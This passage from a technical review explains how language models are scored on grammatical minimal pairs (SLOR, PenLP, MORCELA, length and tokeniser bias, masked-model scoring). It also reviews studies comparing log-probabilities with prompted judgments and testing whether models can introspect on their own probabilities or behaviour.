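| No students have ever lived here | Most students have ever lived here | Frequency of "no" and "most" |
| The tourist yodels | The tourist yodel | Frequency of the verb forms, possibly token count |
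| She relied on him | She relied him | One word |
| The bureaucrat was bribed deliberately | The bureaucrat bribes deliberately | One word, and frequency of the verb forms |

### Mean log-probability, PenLP and SLOR

Researchers have tried to correct for these differences with arithmetic. Write LP for the string log-probability, n for the number of tokens, and U for the summed log frequency, which is what the log-probability would be if each token's probability were simply its share of all tokens in a large body of text. Three normalised scores are in common use:

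- Mean log-probability = LP / n
- PenLP = LP / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.8
- SLOR = (LP − U) / n

PenLP, short for penalised log-probability, comes from machine translation, where programs use it to compare candidate translations of different lengths. It divides a sentence's log-probability by a number that grows more slowly than n, the number of tokens. When a sentence goes from 8 to 16 tokens, the divisor for the mean log-probability doubles, but PenLP's divisor rises only from 1.86 to 2.72.

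SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, is the only one of the three that corrects for word frequency. Its formula is easier to understand after writing both sums out token by token. LP is the sum of log P(tᵢ | context), where the context is everything before the token, and U is the sum of log P(tᵢ). Subtracting one from the other gives:

SLOR = (1/n) × Σ log [P(tᵢ | context) / P(tᵢ)]

Each term compares a token's probability in context with its overall probability. The term is positive if the context makes the token more likely, negative if the context makes it less likely, and zero if the context makes no difference. Statisticians call this log ratio pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly two things are associated. SLOR is therefore the average association between a token and its context. A SLOR of 4.0 means that the tokens are, on a geometric average, about 55 times as probable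 in context as their frequencies alone would make them.

Subtracting each word's log frequency from its log-probability in context can cancel the effect of rarity. Suppose "cat" has a log frequency of −10 and a log-probability of −8 in its sentence, while "yak" has −14 and −12. Each word then contributes 2 to the sum. This works only if a rarer word's log-probability falls by exactly as much as its log frequency, which it may not.

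The scores can disagree even about a simple case. Here are two sentences with invented numbers:

| | Sentence A | Sentence B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8 | 10 | |
| Summed log frequency | −62 | −70 | |
| String log-probability | −30 | −33 | A |
| Mean log-probability | −3.75 | −3.30 | B |
| PenLP | −16.2 | −15.9 | B |
| SLOR | 4.0 | 3.7 | A |

Suppose B is A with two extra tokens, and the other eight keep their probabilities. Each extra token has a log probability of −1.5, so the raw sum falls. The mean rises, because −1.5 is well above A's mean of −3.75. Adding predictable words can raise any sentence's mean in this way. The extra tokens are also very common words, with a log frequency of −4 each. Their association with the context is −1.5 + 4 = 2.5, below A's average of 4.0, so SLOR falls.

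If A is the grammatical sentence, the model passes on the raw sum and SLOR and fails on the other two scores, and if B is, the results are reversed. A tester who picks the score after seeing the results can therefore make a model look better or worse.

### Where the scores came from

Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced SLOR in 2012, and Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin made it popular for this purpose in a 2017 article in *Cognitive Science*. Lau and his colleagues wanted to know whether probability could account for acceptability, meaning how good a sentence sounds to speakers, so they collected ratings from online workers and compared several ways of turning a probability into a rating. SLOR worked best with the models of the time, simple recurrent networks and n-gram models (which predict a word from the few words before it). *Frequency, Acceptability, and Selection* (2020)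 describes their broader argument that probabilistic models can capture much of what people know about grammaticality and explain why acceptability comes in degrees.

Lau and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 with newer models. They used software to translate 50 sentences from English Wikipedia into Czech, Spanish, German and French and back, which introduced many kinds of errors. They then recruited 20 people to rate each of the 250 sentences, originals and translations, for naturalness on a four-point scale. SLOR was generally the best score for left-to-right models. The exception was GPT-2, for which PenLP had a correlation of 0.56 with the ratings and SLOR had 0.38.

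SLOR also did poorly in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (Wang, Kelly and Reitter, 2019), which used 744 sentences from essays by learners of English. For every language model tested, subtracting a word-frequency term without dividing by length worked better than SLOR. The comparison is not quite like for like, because Wang and colleagues first rescaled the log-probabilities to lie between 0 and 1 and adjusted them for spelling mistakes. Still, a correction that works for machine-translated sentences may not work for learners' essays.

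All of these studies scored sentences one at a time and compared the scores with ratings. The sentences differed in length and vocabulary, so the scores needed some correction. Most of those differences are absent between the two sentences of a minimal pair, so a correction designed for unrelated sentences may make the comparison less accurate.

### Fitting the correction to the model

SLOR gives log frequency the same weight as log-probability, and applies that weight to every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, let the data decide instead. Their score, MORCELA (Magnitude-Optimized Regression for Controlling Effects on Linguistic Acceptability), adds two adjustable numbers to SLOR:

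MORCELA = (LP − βU + γ) / n

β controls how strongly the score corrects for frequency. Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR, and setting both to 0 gives the mean log-probability. A positive γ adds γ/n to every sentence's score, which helps short sentences more than long ones.

To find the two numbers for a model, Tjuatja and colleagues fit a linear regression to human ratings:

rating ≈ a × LP/n + b × U/n + c × 1/n + d

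They then set β = −b/a and γ = c/a, which rewrites the regression in the form above.

The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, came from native speakers in the United States and covered 1,450 sentences from minimal pairs in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The researchers who collected them had judged the two sentences of each pair equally plausible. The models came from the Pythia and OPT families and had between 14 million and 30 billion parameters. Tjuatja and colleagues fitted β and γ on four fifths of the sentences and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. Testing on sentences not used for fitting guards against a score that does well only because it has two more numbers to adjust.

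MORCELA correlated better with the ratings than SLOR did in every model. The gains were largest for the two biggest Pythia models. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation was about 0.66 for MORCELA, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.33 for the raw sum. When the researchers split the human raters into two random groups, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.86, so even the best score fell well short of the agreement between people.

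The fitted values changed with model size:

| Model | Parameters | β (frequency) | γ (length) | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.89 | 8.2 | 0.38 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.83 | 9.8 | 0.57 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.70 | 11.6 | 0.65 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.65 | 11.6 | 0.66 |
| OPT | 125 million | 0.74 | 13.4 | 0.61 |
| OPT | 30 billion | 0.61 | 14.2 | 0.65 |

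β is below 1 in every model, so SLOR corrects too much for frequency, and the excess is greater for larger models. γ is always positive, so dividing by n also corrects too much for length. One likely reason is that a model has little context for the first words of a sentence and predicts them badly. A short sentence has fewer later words over which to spread that initial cost, so its average suffers more.

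Fitting the length parameter γ alone produced most of the gain, while fitting the frequency parameter β alone produced little or none. Fitting both was still worthwhile for every model except the smallest Pythia, by statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters.

With the values for the largest Pythia model, sentence A in the earlier example scores 2.70 and sentence B scores 2.38. Because A has the rarer words, the weaker frequency correction shifts the comparison towards B by 0.27, but the length term shifts it back by 0.29. A's lead therefore stays close to the 0.3 it has under SLOR. If the longer sentence in a pair had the rarer words, both adjustments would favour the shorter sentence and could reverse the result.

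Tjuatja and colleagues suggest that larger models need less frequency correction because they are better at predicting rare words in context. For example, a chemical's name is rare in general but not in an article about that chemical. To test this explanation, they used about 100 million tokens of text to measure how steeply each Pythia model's log-probabilities fell as tokens became rarer. Consistent with the explanation, the slope was generally shallower in models that needed less frequency correction (a lower β).

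β may also be below 1 because the regression assumes that word frequency distorts the model's probabilities but not the human ratings. Poliak, Chen and Gibson (2025) argue in *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures* that frequency affects people too. One of their examples is "What did Mary whine that John bought?", which sounds worse than the same question with a more common verb such as "say". If people rate sentences lower for rare words, a score that removes the whole effect of frequency will match their ratings less well. This could explain why β is below 1, but not why it falls as models grow, because the human ratings were the same for every model.

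The same problem affects γ. If speakers rated the shorter sentences in this collection higher, the regression would raise γ even if the model needed no correction for length. A fitted score is therefore good for predicting ratings but less suitable as a neutral measure of what a model knows. The fitted values also come from English sentences and two model families, and Tjuatja and colleagues expect them to change with more data.

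### Pairs of unequal length

The two sentences in a minimal pair can have the same number of words but different numbers of tokens. Ueda, Mita and Komachi (2024) reported in *Minimal-pair Paradigmデータセットにおけるトークン長バイアスの分析と改善* that this mismatch biases results across languages and datasets, and found that matching token counts reduces the bias.

Requiring both sentences in a pair to be the same length excludes many pairs. Ellipsis, for instance, leaves words out by definition, so the rule would exclude much of it. Liu and colleagues built ZhoBLiMP, a Chinese benchmark of about 35,000 pairs in 118 sets, without requiring equal lengths. Between 34% and 42% of its pairs differ in token count, depending on the tokeniser. Liu and colleagues prefer to keep these pairs and correct the score.

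To measure the bias, they trained small models from scratch on Chinese text and split the benchmark into three groups, according to whether the good sentence had more tokens than the bad one, fewer, or the same number. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 160 million parameters and a tokeniser based on Llama's. The last row uses LP divided by the square root of n, which is the α = 0.5 case of a new score, LP/n^α, with α between 0 (the raw sum) and 1 (the mean).

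| Score | Equal length | Good sentence longer | Good sentence shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 88.2% | 60.8% | 95.6% |
| Mean | 88.2% | 96.8% | 66.2% |
| PenLP | 88.2% | 83.5% | 87.1% |
| SLOR | 90.0% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| MORCELA | 90.1% | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| LP / √n | 88.2% | 81.6% | 87.6% |

The model looks poor under the raw sum when the good sentence is longer and excellent when it is shorter. The pattern reverses under the mean. Both rows use the same model and the same pairs, so the reversal comes entirely from the choice of score.

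Most of this does not show in overall accuracy, because gains on one group offset losses on the other. Averaged over three tokenisers, it ranged only from 82.6% for the mean to 86.2% for MORCELA. A researcher who compared only those figures might conclude that the choice of score hardly matters, and then draw quite wrong conclusions about a particular construction.

Liu and colleagues judge a score by how closely accuracy on the two unequal groups matches accuracy on the equal-length group. Of the α values they tried, 0.5 came closest, with an average gap of 3.9 percentage points, against 19.7 for the raw sum and 16.3 for the mean. PenLP, an existing score, had a smaller gap of 3.4 points and slightly higher overall accuracy. The two scores give similar results because, for sentences of 8 to 10 tokens, PenLP's divisor grows at about the same rate as √n, the divisor when α is 0.5. For long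 sentences, PenLP corrects more strongly.

This way of judging scores assumes that pairs of unequal length are no harder than the others, which may be false because the groups contain different constructions. A model could be worse at ellipsis than at classifiers (the words that Chinese puts between a number and a noun), and a score that made the two accuracies equal would hide that weakness. The table shows that the raw sum and the mean are biased in opposite directions, but it does not show that the best score would make accuracy equal across all three groups.

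The tokeniser also affects the comparison. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the same amount of text with a tokeniser that treated each Chinese character as a token and with one that merged characters into words. The number of equal-length pairs ranged from 20,584 with the Llama-based tokeniser to 23,347 with the character tokeniser. The best β, MORCELA's weight on token frequency, was 0.7 with the word tokeniser and 0.1 with the character tokeniser. A character's frequency is a poor guide to the frequency of the word it belongs to, which may be why correcting for it helped so little. Values fitted to one model may therefore be useless for another, even one of the same size.

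### Masked models

Masked language models such as BERT are trained to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides, rather than to predict text from left to right. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) explain in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that the chain rule can't be applied to such a model directly, and that there is no simple way to get the probability of a sentence.

*Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a substitute for a sentence's log-probability, called the pseudo-log-likelihood. The tester hides each token in turn, records the log-probability that the model gives it from the rest of the sentence, and adds up the results. The total is not the logarithm of a true probability, because the underlying values do not sum to one over all sentences. Lau and colleagues used the same calculation with BERT and found that PenLP was clearly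 the best way to normalise it. With PenLP, the scores from one version of BERT had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ratings, close to the 0.75 that a single human rater achieved against the average of the others.

Hiding one token at a time inflates a word's score when the tokeniser splits the word. Suppose it splits "ostrich" into "os" and "trich". When the tester hides "os", the model can easily predict it from "trich", and when the tester hides "trich", the model can predict it from "os". With invented probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the word's total log probability is −0.16, even if nothing else in the sentence suggests an ostrich. A common word like "duck" is a single token, so the model has to predict it from the other words in the sentence. With an invented probability of 0.002, its log probability is −6.2, so the rare word scores far better than the common one.

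Kauf and Ivanova fix this by hiding the token being scored together with any later pieces of the same word. The model then predicts "os" without seeing "trich", and "trich" with "os" in view. If "os" now has a probability of 0.001, the word's negative log-probability is 7.0, slightly higher than that of "duck", as expected for a rarer word. They also tried hiding all the other pieces of the word each time, but this did less well. It ignores that "os" makes "trich" likely, so it underestimates the probability of long words.

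Their version agreed better with the scores of left-to-right models. They also found that the choice between these methods affects results on BLiMP, whose pairs are tightly controlled. If only one of the two competing words is split into several tokens, the original method unfairly favours that word, whichever sentence it is in. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't correct this, because the sum already includes the inflated values.

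### Choosing a score or a better pair

The raw sum is enough when the model is left-to-right and both sentences have the same number of tokens. The mean and PenLP divide both sums by the same number, so they can't change which sentence scores higher. SLOR and MORCELA can, because the two sentences may still differ in word frequency, but it's better to control for frequency in the test design. If half the pairs have a plural subject and half a singular one, a model that always favours "is" will score 50%, and separate accuracies for the two halves will reveal the bias. The two-prefix method avoids the problem because the critical word stays the same.

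If the two sentences in a pair differ in length only because of tokenisation, the tester can usually replace a noun or verb with one that has the right number of tokens. The tester needs to check the token counts for every model under test, since their tokenisers differ.

Sometimes the construction makes the lengths unequal. The tester can still rebuild the pair about the bureaucrat by changing the bad sentence to "\*The bureaucrat had bribed deliberately". Both sentences then have five words, and "bribed" still lacks its object. The tester can also keep the original pair and compare only the probability of "deliberately" after the two beginnings. Because the word is the same both times, its length and overall frequency can't decide the result. This works only if the error shows up at that word, as it does here, because after "bribes" a reader expects to learn who took the bribe.

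Scoring only part of a sentence can favour the wrong form of a word. In many tokenisers, the space between two words belongs to the second word, so the probability of a word's last token doesn't include the probability that the word ends there. For example, a tester might score only the verbs in "The tourist yodels loudly" and "\*The tourist yodel loudly", using a tokeniser that splits "yodels" into "yodel" and "s". If "yodel" has a probability of 0.001 after "The tourist", and "s" then has a probability of 0.9, "yodels" gets 0.0009 and "yodel" gets 0.001, so the wrong form wins. The correct form can't score higher, however probable the "s" is, because adding a token never raises the product.

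Including the next word solves the problem. After "yodel", the "s" takes nine tenths of the probability, which leaves a tenth for everything else, including "loudly". If "loudly" has a probability of 0.05 after "yodels" and 0.005 after "yodel", the correct version is nine times as probable. The scored region should therefore run at least one token past the word. Whole-sentence scoring does this automatically, unless the word ends the sentence and the tester has left out the full stop.

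Normalisation is for cases where none of this is possible, such as when a researcher has to use an existing benchmark with unequal pairs. PenLP or LP/√n is then more sensible than the mean, at least for short sentences. The raw sum should appear alongside it, and if the two disagree about a construction, the result depends too much on the choice of score to support a claim about grammar. For predicting ratings of unrelated sentences, SLOR is a reasonable default, and MORCELA is better if there are enough ratings to fit it. Both need token frequencies, ideally from the model's own training text. Tjuatja and colleagues had no access to OPT's training text, so they estimated its token frequencies from text generated by the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, the largest they tested. Correcting for length or frequency does not remove differences in message probability.

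Several checks can show whether length or frequency affects a result. The simplest is to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the good sentence is longer, shorter and equal in tokens, as Liu and colleagues did. Another is to calculate the accuracy of a rule that uses no grammatical information. On the pairs in their benchmark that differ in token count, always picking the sentence with fewer tokens would be right 63% of the time with the Llama-based tokeniser, so a model's accuracy of 63% on those pairs would be no evidence of grammatical knowledge. The equivalent rule for frequency always picks the sentence with the higher summed log frequency.

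A regression can examine length and frequency together. For each pair, the tester subtracts the bad sentence's log-probability from the good one's and predicts this margin from the differences in token count and summed log frequency. The intercept estimates the average margin for pairs matched on both. If the raw margins are large but the intercept is close to zero, length and frequency probably account for most of the model's apparent success. The tester should run a separate regression for each construction, because otherwise a difference between constructions could be mistaken for an effect of length.

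## How far do log-probabilities and prompted answers agree?

Two scoring methods can reach the same accuracy and still disagree about many pairs. If each gets 80 of 100 pairs right, they choose the same sentence in all 100 pairs if they fail on the same 20, but in only 60 if their failures don't overlap. This disagreement matters to a linguist who wants to know which constructions a model has learned, because the conclusion depends on which pairs the model gets wrong, but someone who only wants to rank models can ignore it.

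### From word prediction to sentence comparison

Hu and Levy started with a task in which the model's prediction is the correct answer. The tester can directly read the model's probabilities for the word after "The keys to the cabinet", or give the model the same words, ask "What word is most likely to come next?", and read the probabilities of the possible answers. If prompting recovered the model's predictions perfectly, the two sets of probabilities would be identical.

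They then moved away from next-word prediction in steps:

| Task | Material | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Supply the last word |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Pick the likelier last word |
| Sentence judgment | 735 grammatical minimal pairs | Judge each sentence alone |
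| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | Pick the better sentence |

Of the 735 pairs, 345 came from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP. For every task, Hu and Levy compared log-probabilities with three wordings of the prompt: a short question, an instruction that opens with "You are a helpful writing assistant", and a longer question placed after the sentence.

Hu and Levy tested six models, all far weaker than current ones. Three were Google's Flan-T5 models, which have 80 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained to follow instructions. These models fill in gaps in a text, so Hu and Levy scored sentences by hiding one word at a time. The other three came from OpenAI. Text-curie-001 is a plain GPT-3 model, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are GPT-3.5 models with further training on instructions. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities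 for its chat models.

Log-probabilities gave the best results in nearly every case. The few exceptions in English came from the two word tasks. The smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when given an instruction, and the largest did relatively well with the long question. So did the two GPT-3.5 models when comparing words.

Prompted answers were more accurate when the model saw both sentences than when it saw one at a time, at least for models that did better than chance. The single-sentence results don't compare the methods fairly, because Hu and Levy's scoring requires the model to accept the good sentence and reject the bad one, while log-probability comparison only requires it to rank them. Showing the model both sentences makes the comparison fairer, since both methods then require only a choice between the two, and log-probabilities still did better in English.

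The result was different for Chinese. In a small follow-up, text-davinci-003 chose the right sentence in about 60% of Chinese pairs when scored by log-probability and in about 80% when given the side-by-side prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model trained mainly on English handles an isolated Chinese sentence badly and benefits from the Chinese text in the prompt. If so, putting unrelated Chinese text before each sentence should make the log-probability comparison more accurate. The result also shows that a log-probability depends on the text before the sentence, or the lack of it, so it is not a context-free measure of knowledge.

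### How agreement changed with the task

To measure agreement pair by pair, Hu and Levy computed the Pearson correlation between the log-probability margin and a similar margin for the prompted answers. The correlation is 1 if the two margins rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. For a forced choice, the prompted margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. For single-sentence questions, it is the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" for the two sentences.

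The first three columns of figures below are the paper's averages over all six models. The last column is the average over the three wordings, excluding Flan-T5 small and text-curie-001, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Task | Short question | Instruction | Long question | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Word comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
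| Sentence judgment | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Sentence comparison | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Hu and Levy conclude that agreement gets worse as the task and the wording move away from predicting the next word. This is true of the averages, but two things exaggerate the trend. First, the measure changes after the first row, word prediction, where they correlated the log-probabilities of the correct last words instead of margins. Some last words are much easier to guess than others, and even a poor prompt will reflect that difference. A margin compares two candidates in the same context, which removes much of this shared variation.

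Flan-T5 small and text-curie-001 also pull down the results in the bottom row. Their correlations in sentence comparison ranged from −0.32 to 0.00, which suggests that they couldn't do the task at all. For the other four models, the correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.49, about the same as for comparing words. Agreement was lowest when these four judged one sentence at a time, even though Hu and Levy rank that task as closer to word prediction than sentence comparison is. Showing both sentences therefore seems to matter more for agreement than how close the task is to word prediction, at least for models that can answer the question.

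A correlation of 0.44 is still modest. Its square is about 0.19, so a linear fit on the log-probability margins accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the answer margins.

### Twenty-one open models

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the comparison with much larger models. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 670 pairs from BLiMP, ten from each of its 67 sets, and 378 from collections of examples published in *Linguistic Inquiry*. They limited the *Linguistic Inquiry* pairs to those that differ in a single word.

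They wrote eight prompts. Five are forced choices between two sentences. These ask which is better English, which is grammatically correct, which is more acceptable, and (in two wordings) which the model is more likely to produce. The other three show one sentence and ask whether it is grammatical, whether it is acceptable, or whether the model would produce it. Every prompt asks for "1" or "2" and ends with "My answer is", so that the next token should be a number rather than an opening like "Sure".

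Write S₁ for the grammatical sentence and S₂ for the ungrammatical one. The preference according to log-probabilities is:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

For a forced choice, Song and colleagues ran both orders, p₁ with S₁ first and p₂ with S₂ first, and averaged the two preferences:

ΔMeta = ½ × [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))]

A positive value means the model prefers the grammatical sentence. Suppose again that a model gives "1" a probability of 0.70 when the good sentence comes first and 0.55 when it comes second. The first bracket is log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 and the second is log(0.45/0.55) = −0.20, so ΔMeta is 0.32 and the pair counts as correct. The model's bias towards "1" raises the first bracket and lowers the second, so averaging them removes most of its effect.

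For a single-sentence question, they took the model's preference for "1" over "2" on the good sentence and subtracted its preference on the bad one. As under Pasternak's rule, a model can then get the pair right even if it accepts both sentences, which makes the comparison with log-probabilities fairer than in Hu and Levy's version.

All 21 models did better than chance with every method and prompt, and most were accurate under both methods. Failure to understand the question therefore can't fully explain the disagreements that Song and colleagues found.

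### What a kappa of 0.25 means

Song and colleagues measured how often the two methods picked the same sentence with Cohen's kappa, and got about 0.25 across models and prompts. Two accurate methods will agree on most pairs even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, because both usually pick the good sentence. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

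Suppose both methods are right on 85% of pairs and their errors are independent. They are then both right on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of pairs and both wrong on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5%. A kappa of 0.25 adds a quarter of the remaining 25.5%, which brings agreement to about 81%. For 2,000 pairs, the numbers are:

| | Independent errors | Kappa of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods right | 1,445 | 1,509 |
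| Only log-probabilities right | 255 | 191 |
| Only prompted judgment right | 255 | 191 |
| Both methods wrong | 45 | 109 |

The errors overlap more than chance would predict. Each method gets 300 pairs wrong, and 109 of those pairs are the same. The prompted judgment therefore gets 36% of the pairs that log-probability comparison misses wrong, compared with 15% of all pairs. But most of each method's errors are not shared. With figures like these, the two methods would have identical accuracy, yet their errors could support quite different claims about what the model hasn't learned.

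Kappa also depends on how the researchers code the answers. Song and colleagues don't spell out the calculation, but their appendix always treats the grammatical sentence as S₁, and they say they chose kappa because both methods are accurate. This suggests that they coded each answer as a choice of the grammatical or the ungrammatical sentence, as in the example. If they had labelled the sentences in each pair at random, each method would choose each label about half the time, so expected agreement would be 50% and the same 81% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.62. Coding by grammaticality is better here because kappa then measures agreement beyond what the methods' accuracy alone would produce. With a kappa of 0.25, the methods can still agree on most pairs.

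Some of the disagreement may be noise. If a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, a small change to the prompt can reverse its choice, so two wordings of the same question will also produce different answers on some pairs. A fair benchmark for the 0.25 would be the kappa between two such wordings. If that were 0.9, the two methods would clearly be measuring different things, but if it were 0.4, much of the disagreement could come from unstable answers.

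### The reversal with model size

Log-probabilities were more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompted judgments were more accurate from 70 billion up. Song and colleagues confirmed the interaction with a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a correct answer from the method and the logarithm of model size. Its coefficients give the following accuracies, assuming that they measured size in billions of parameters:

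| Parameters | Log-probabilities | Prompted judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 84% | 76% |
| 7 billion | 85% | 83% |
| 70 billion | 85% | 89% |
| 405 billion | 86% | 93% |

These are values on a fitted curve, not measurements of particular models, but they show where the reversal comes from. As models get larger, their accuracy with log-probabilities hardly changes, while their accuracy with prompts rises by 17 percentage points, probably because larger models cope better with the extra demands of answering a question.

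It is less clear why log-probability accuracy stays at around 85%. Some of the remaining errors may come from pairs that are poorly matched in Hu and colleagues' sense, meaning that one sentence's message is more common than the other's. A better model would get these pairs wrong too. A prompt that asks about grammar can lead the model to disregard how common the message is, so prompted accuracy can exceed 85%.

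The 70-billion-parameter threshold is approximate. The two fitted curves cross at about 13.5 billion parameters, well below the point where Song and colleagues saw the order change. The only models they tested between 13 and 70 billion were Qwen models with 32 billion. Models of different sizes also differed in training. The OLMo models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were all base models, while the 123-billion Mistral model was instruction-tuned. The regression has no term for instruction tuning, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from training models to answer questions.

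### Do a model's answers reflect its own probabilities?

Linguists ask people for judgments on the assumption that people can consult their own knowledge of the language. Song and colleagues asked whether models can do something similar, which they call introspection, by drawing on their own probabilities when they answer. A correlation between answers and probabilities isn't enough to show this. If two models have both learned English well, the answers and probabilities of each will favor grammatical sentences, so one model's answers will correlate with the other's probabilities even though it has no access to them.

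They therefore checked whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model. For every combination of models A and B, including each model with itself, they correlated A's ΔMeta with B's ΔDirect across the pairs. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, the correlation should be especially high when A and B are the same model.

This only works if the researchers account for similarity, because a model is always most similar to itself. Song and colleagues sorted the pairs of models into five categories: a model paired with itself, models that differ only in their random seed, the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, other members of the same family, and all other pairs. They also measured similarity directly, as the correlation between the two models' ΔDirect values. The OLMo models with different seeds make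 the closest comparison, since they had the same design and were trained on the same data in a different order.

On 754 of the 1,048 pairs, more than 95% of the models gave the same answer, which made them too easy to be useful. Song and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on the other 294 pairs, where answers could depend more on each model's peculiarities.

On these contested pairs, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. It was no higher within one model than between models that differed only in seed, between base and instruction-tuned versions, or between models in the same family. It was significantly lower only between unrelated models, and the difference was just 0.03.

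A second experiment tested word prediction, since grammatical judgments might require too sophisticated a form of introspection. The model had to choose between two last words of about equal frequency, such as "base" or "untrained" after "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their". The four sets of 1,000 items came from Wikipedia, news articles from October 2024, nonsense sentences and random sequences of words. Items in the last two sets have no correct answer, so shared knowledge of English is less likely to make the models' choices similar.

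With real sentences, the models picked the original word almost every time under both methods. When prompted about the nonsense and random sequences, they chose more or less at random. None of the four sets showed a special link between a model's answers and its own probabilities.

The results for the OLMo models alone are the easiest to read. The middle column shows the average correlation between one OLMo model's answers and another's probabilities, and the last column shows how much the correlation changes when both come from the same model.

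| Items | With another OLMo model | Change for the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Contested minimal pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| All minimal pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. The correlation of 0.36 for all minimal pairs is close to what Hu and Levy found for their stronger models, so agreement seems fairly stable across the two studies. But the correlation is the same whichever model's probabilities one uses.

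Models that differ only in seed are so similar that this comparison could easily miss a real effect. Suppose a model's answers are a noisy copy of its own probabilities, with a correlation of 0.36, and its probabilities correlate at 0.95 with those of a sibling that differs only in seed. Its answers would then correlate at 0.36 × 0.95 ≈ 0.34 with the sibling's probabilities, and a difference of 0.02 is hard to detect.

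The less similar models are more informative. When two models from different families have ΔDirect values that correlate at 0.5, Song and colleagues' regression predicts that, on the contested pairs, one model's answers correlate at about 0.135 with its own probabilities and about 0.134 with the other model's. If the answers were a noisy copy of the model's own probabilities, the second correlation should be half the first, or about 0.07. The answers must therefore contain a lot of information that capable models share, though the model's own probabilities may still make a small contribution.

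In the regression, models from other families also did slightly better than the model itself after controlling for similarity. A model's similarity to itself is exactly 1, the top of the scale, and a straight line fitted mostly to less similar models may predict too high a value there, so this result isn't evidence that a model has more information about other models than about itself.

Repeating the analysis with only the largest models, those with at least 70 billion parameters, also gave no evidence of introspection. This test is weaker because it includes far fewer models, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might behave differently.

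They conclude that the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about language is real but separate from the knowledge it uses to assign probabilities. The evidence more firmly supports a weaker claim, that prompted answers can't stand in for a model's own probabilities. The experiments compare outputs, so they can't show whether a model stores two bodies of knowledge or uses one in two ways. Prompted answers can still be correct without introspection, and in the largest models they were more accurate than the probability comparisons.

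### Self-prediction after training

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had come to the opposite conclusion about introspection using a different kind of test. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its output if asked to continue a list of animals, or whether it would continue a number sequence with an even or an odd number. The researchers then gave the model the actual task and checked the prediction. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

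Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of task.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
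|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other model did, so the results can't be explained simply by one model being better at the task. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at around 35%.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. Where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about itself during the earlier training, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

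Models' ability to predict their own behavior was narrow. They couldn't predict the length of their response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model simulates its next word internally and then works out a property of that word, which would not work for long responses.

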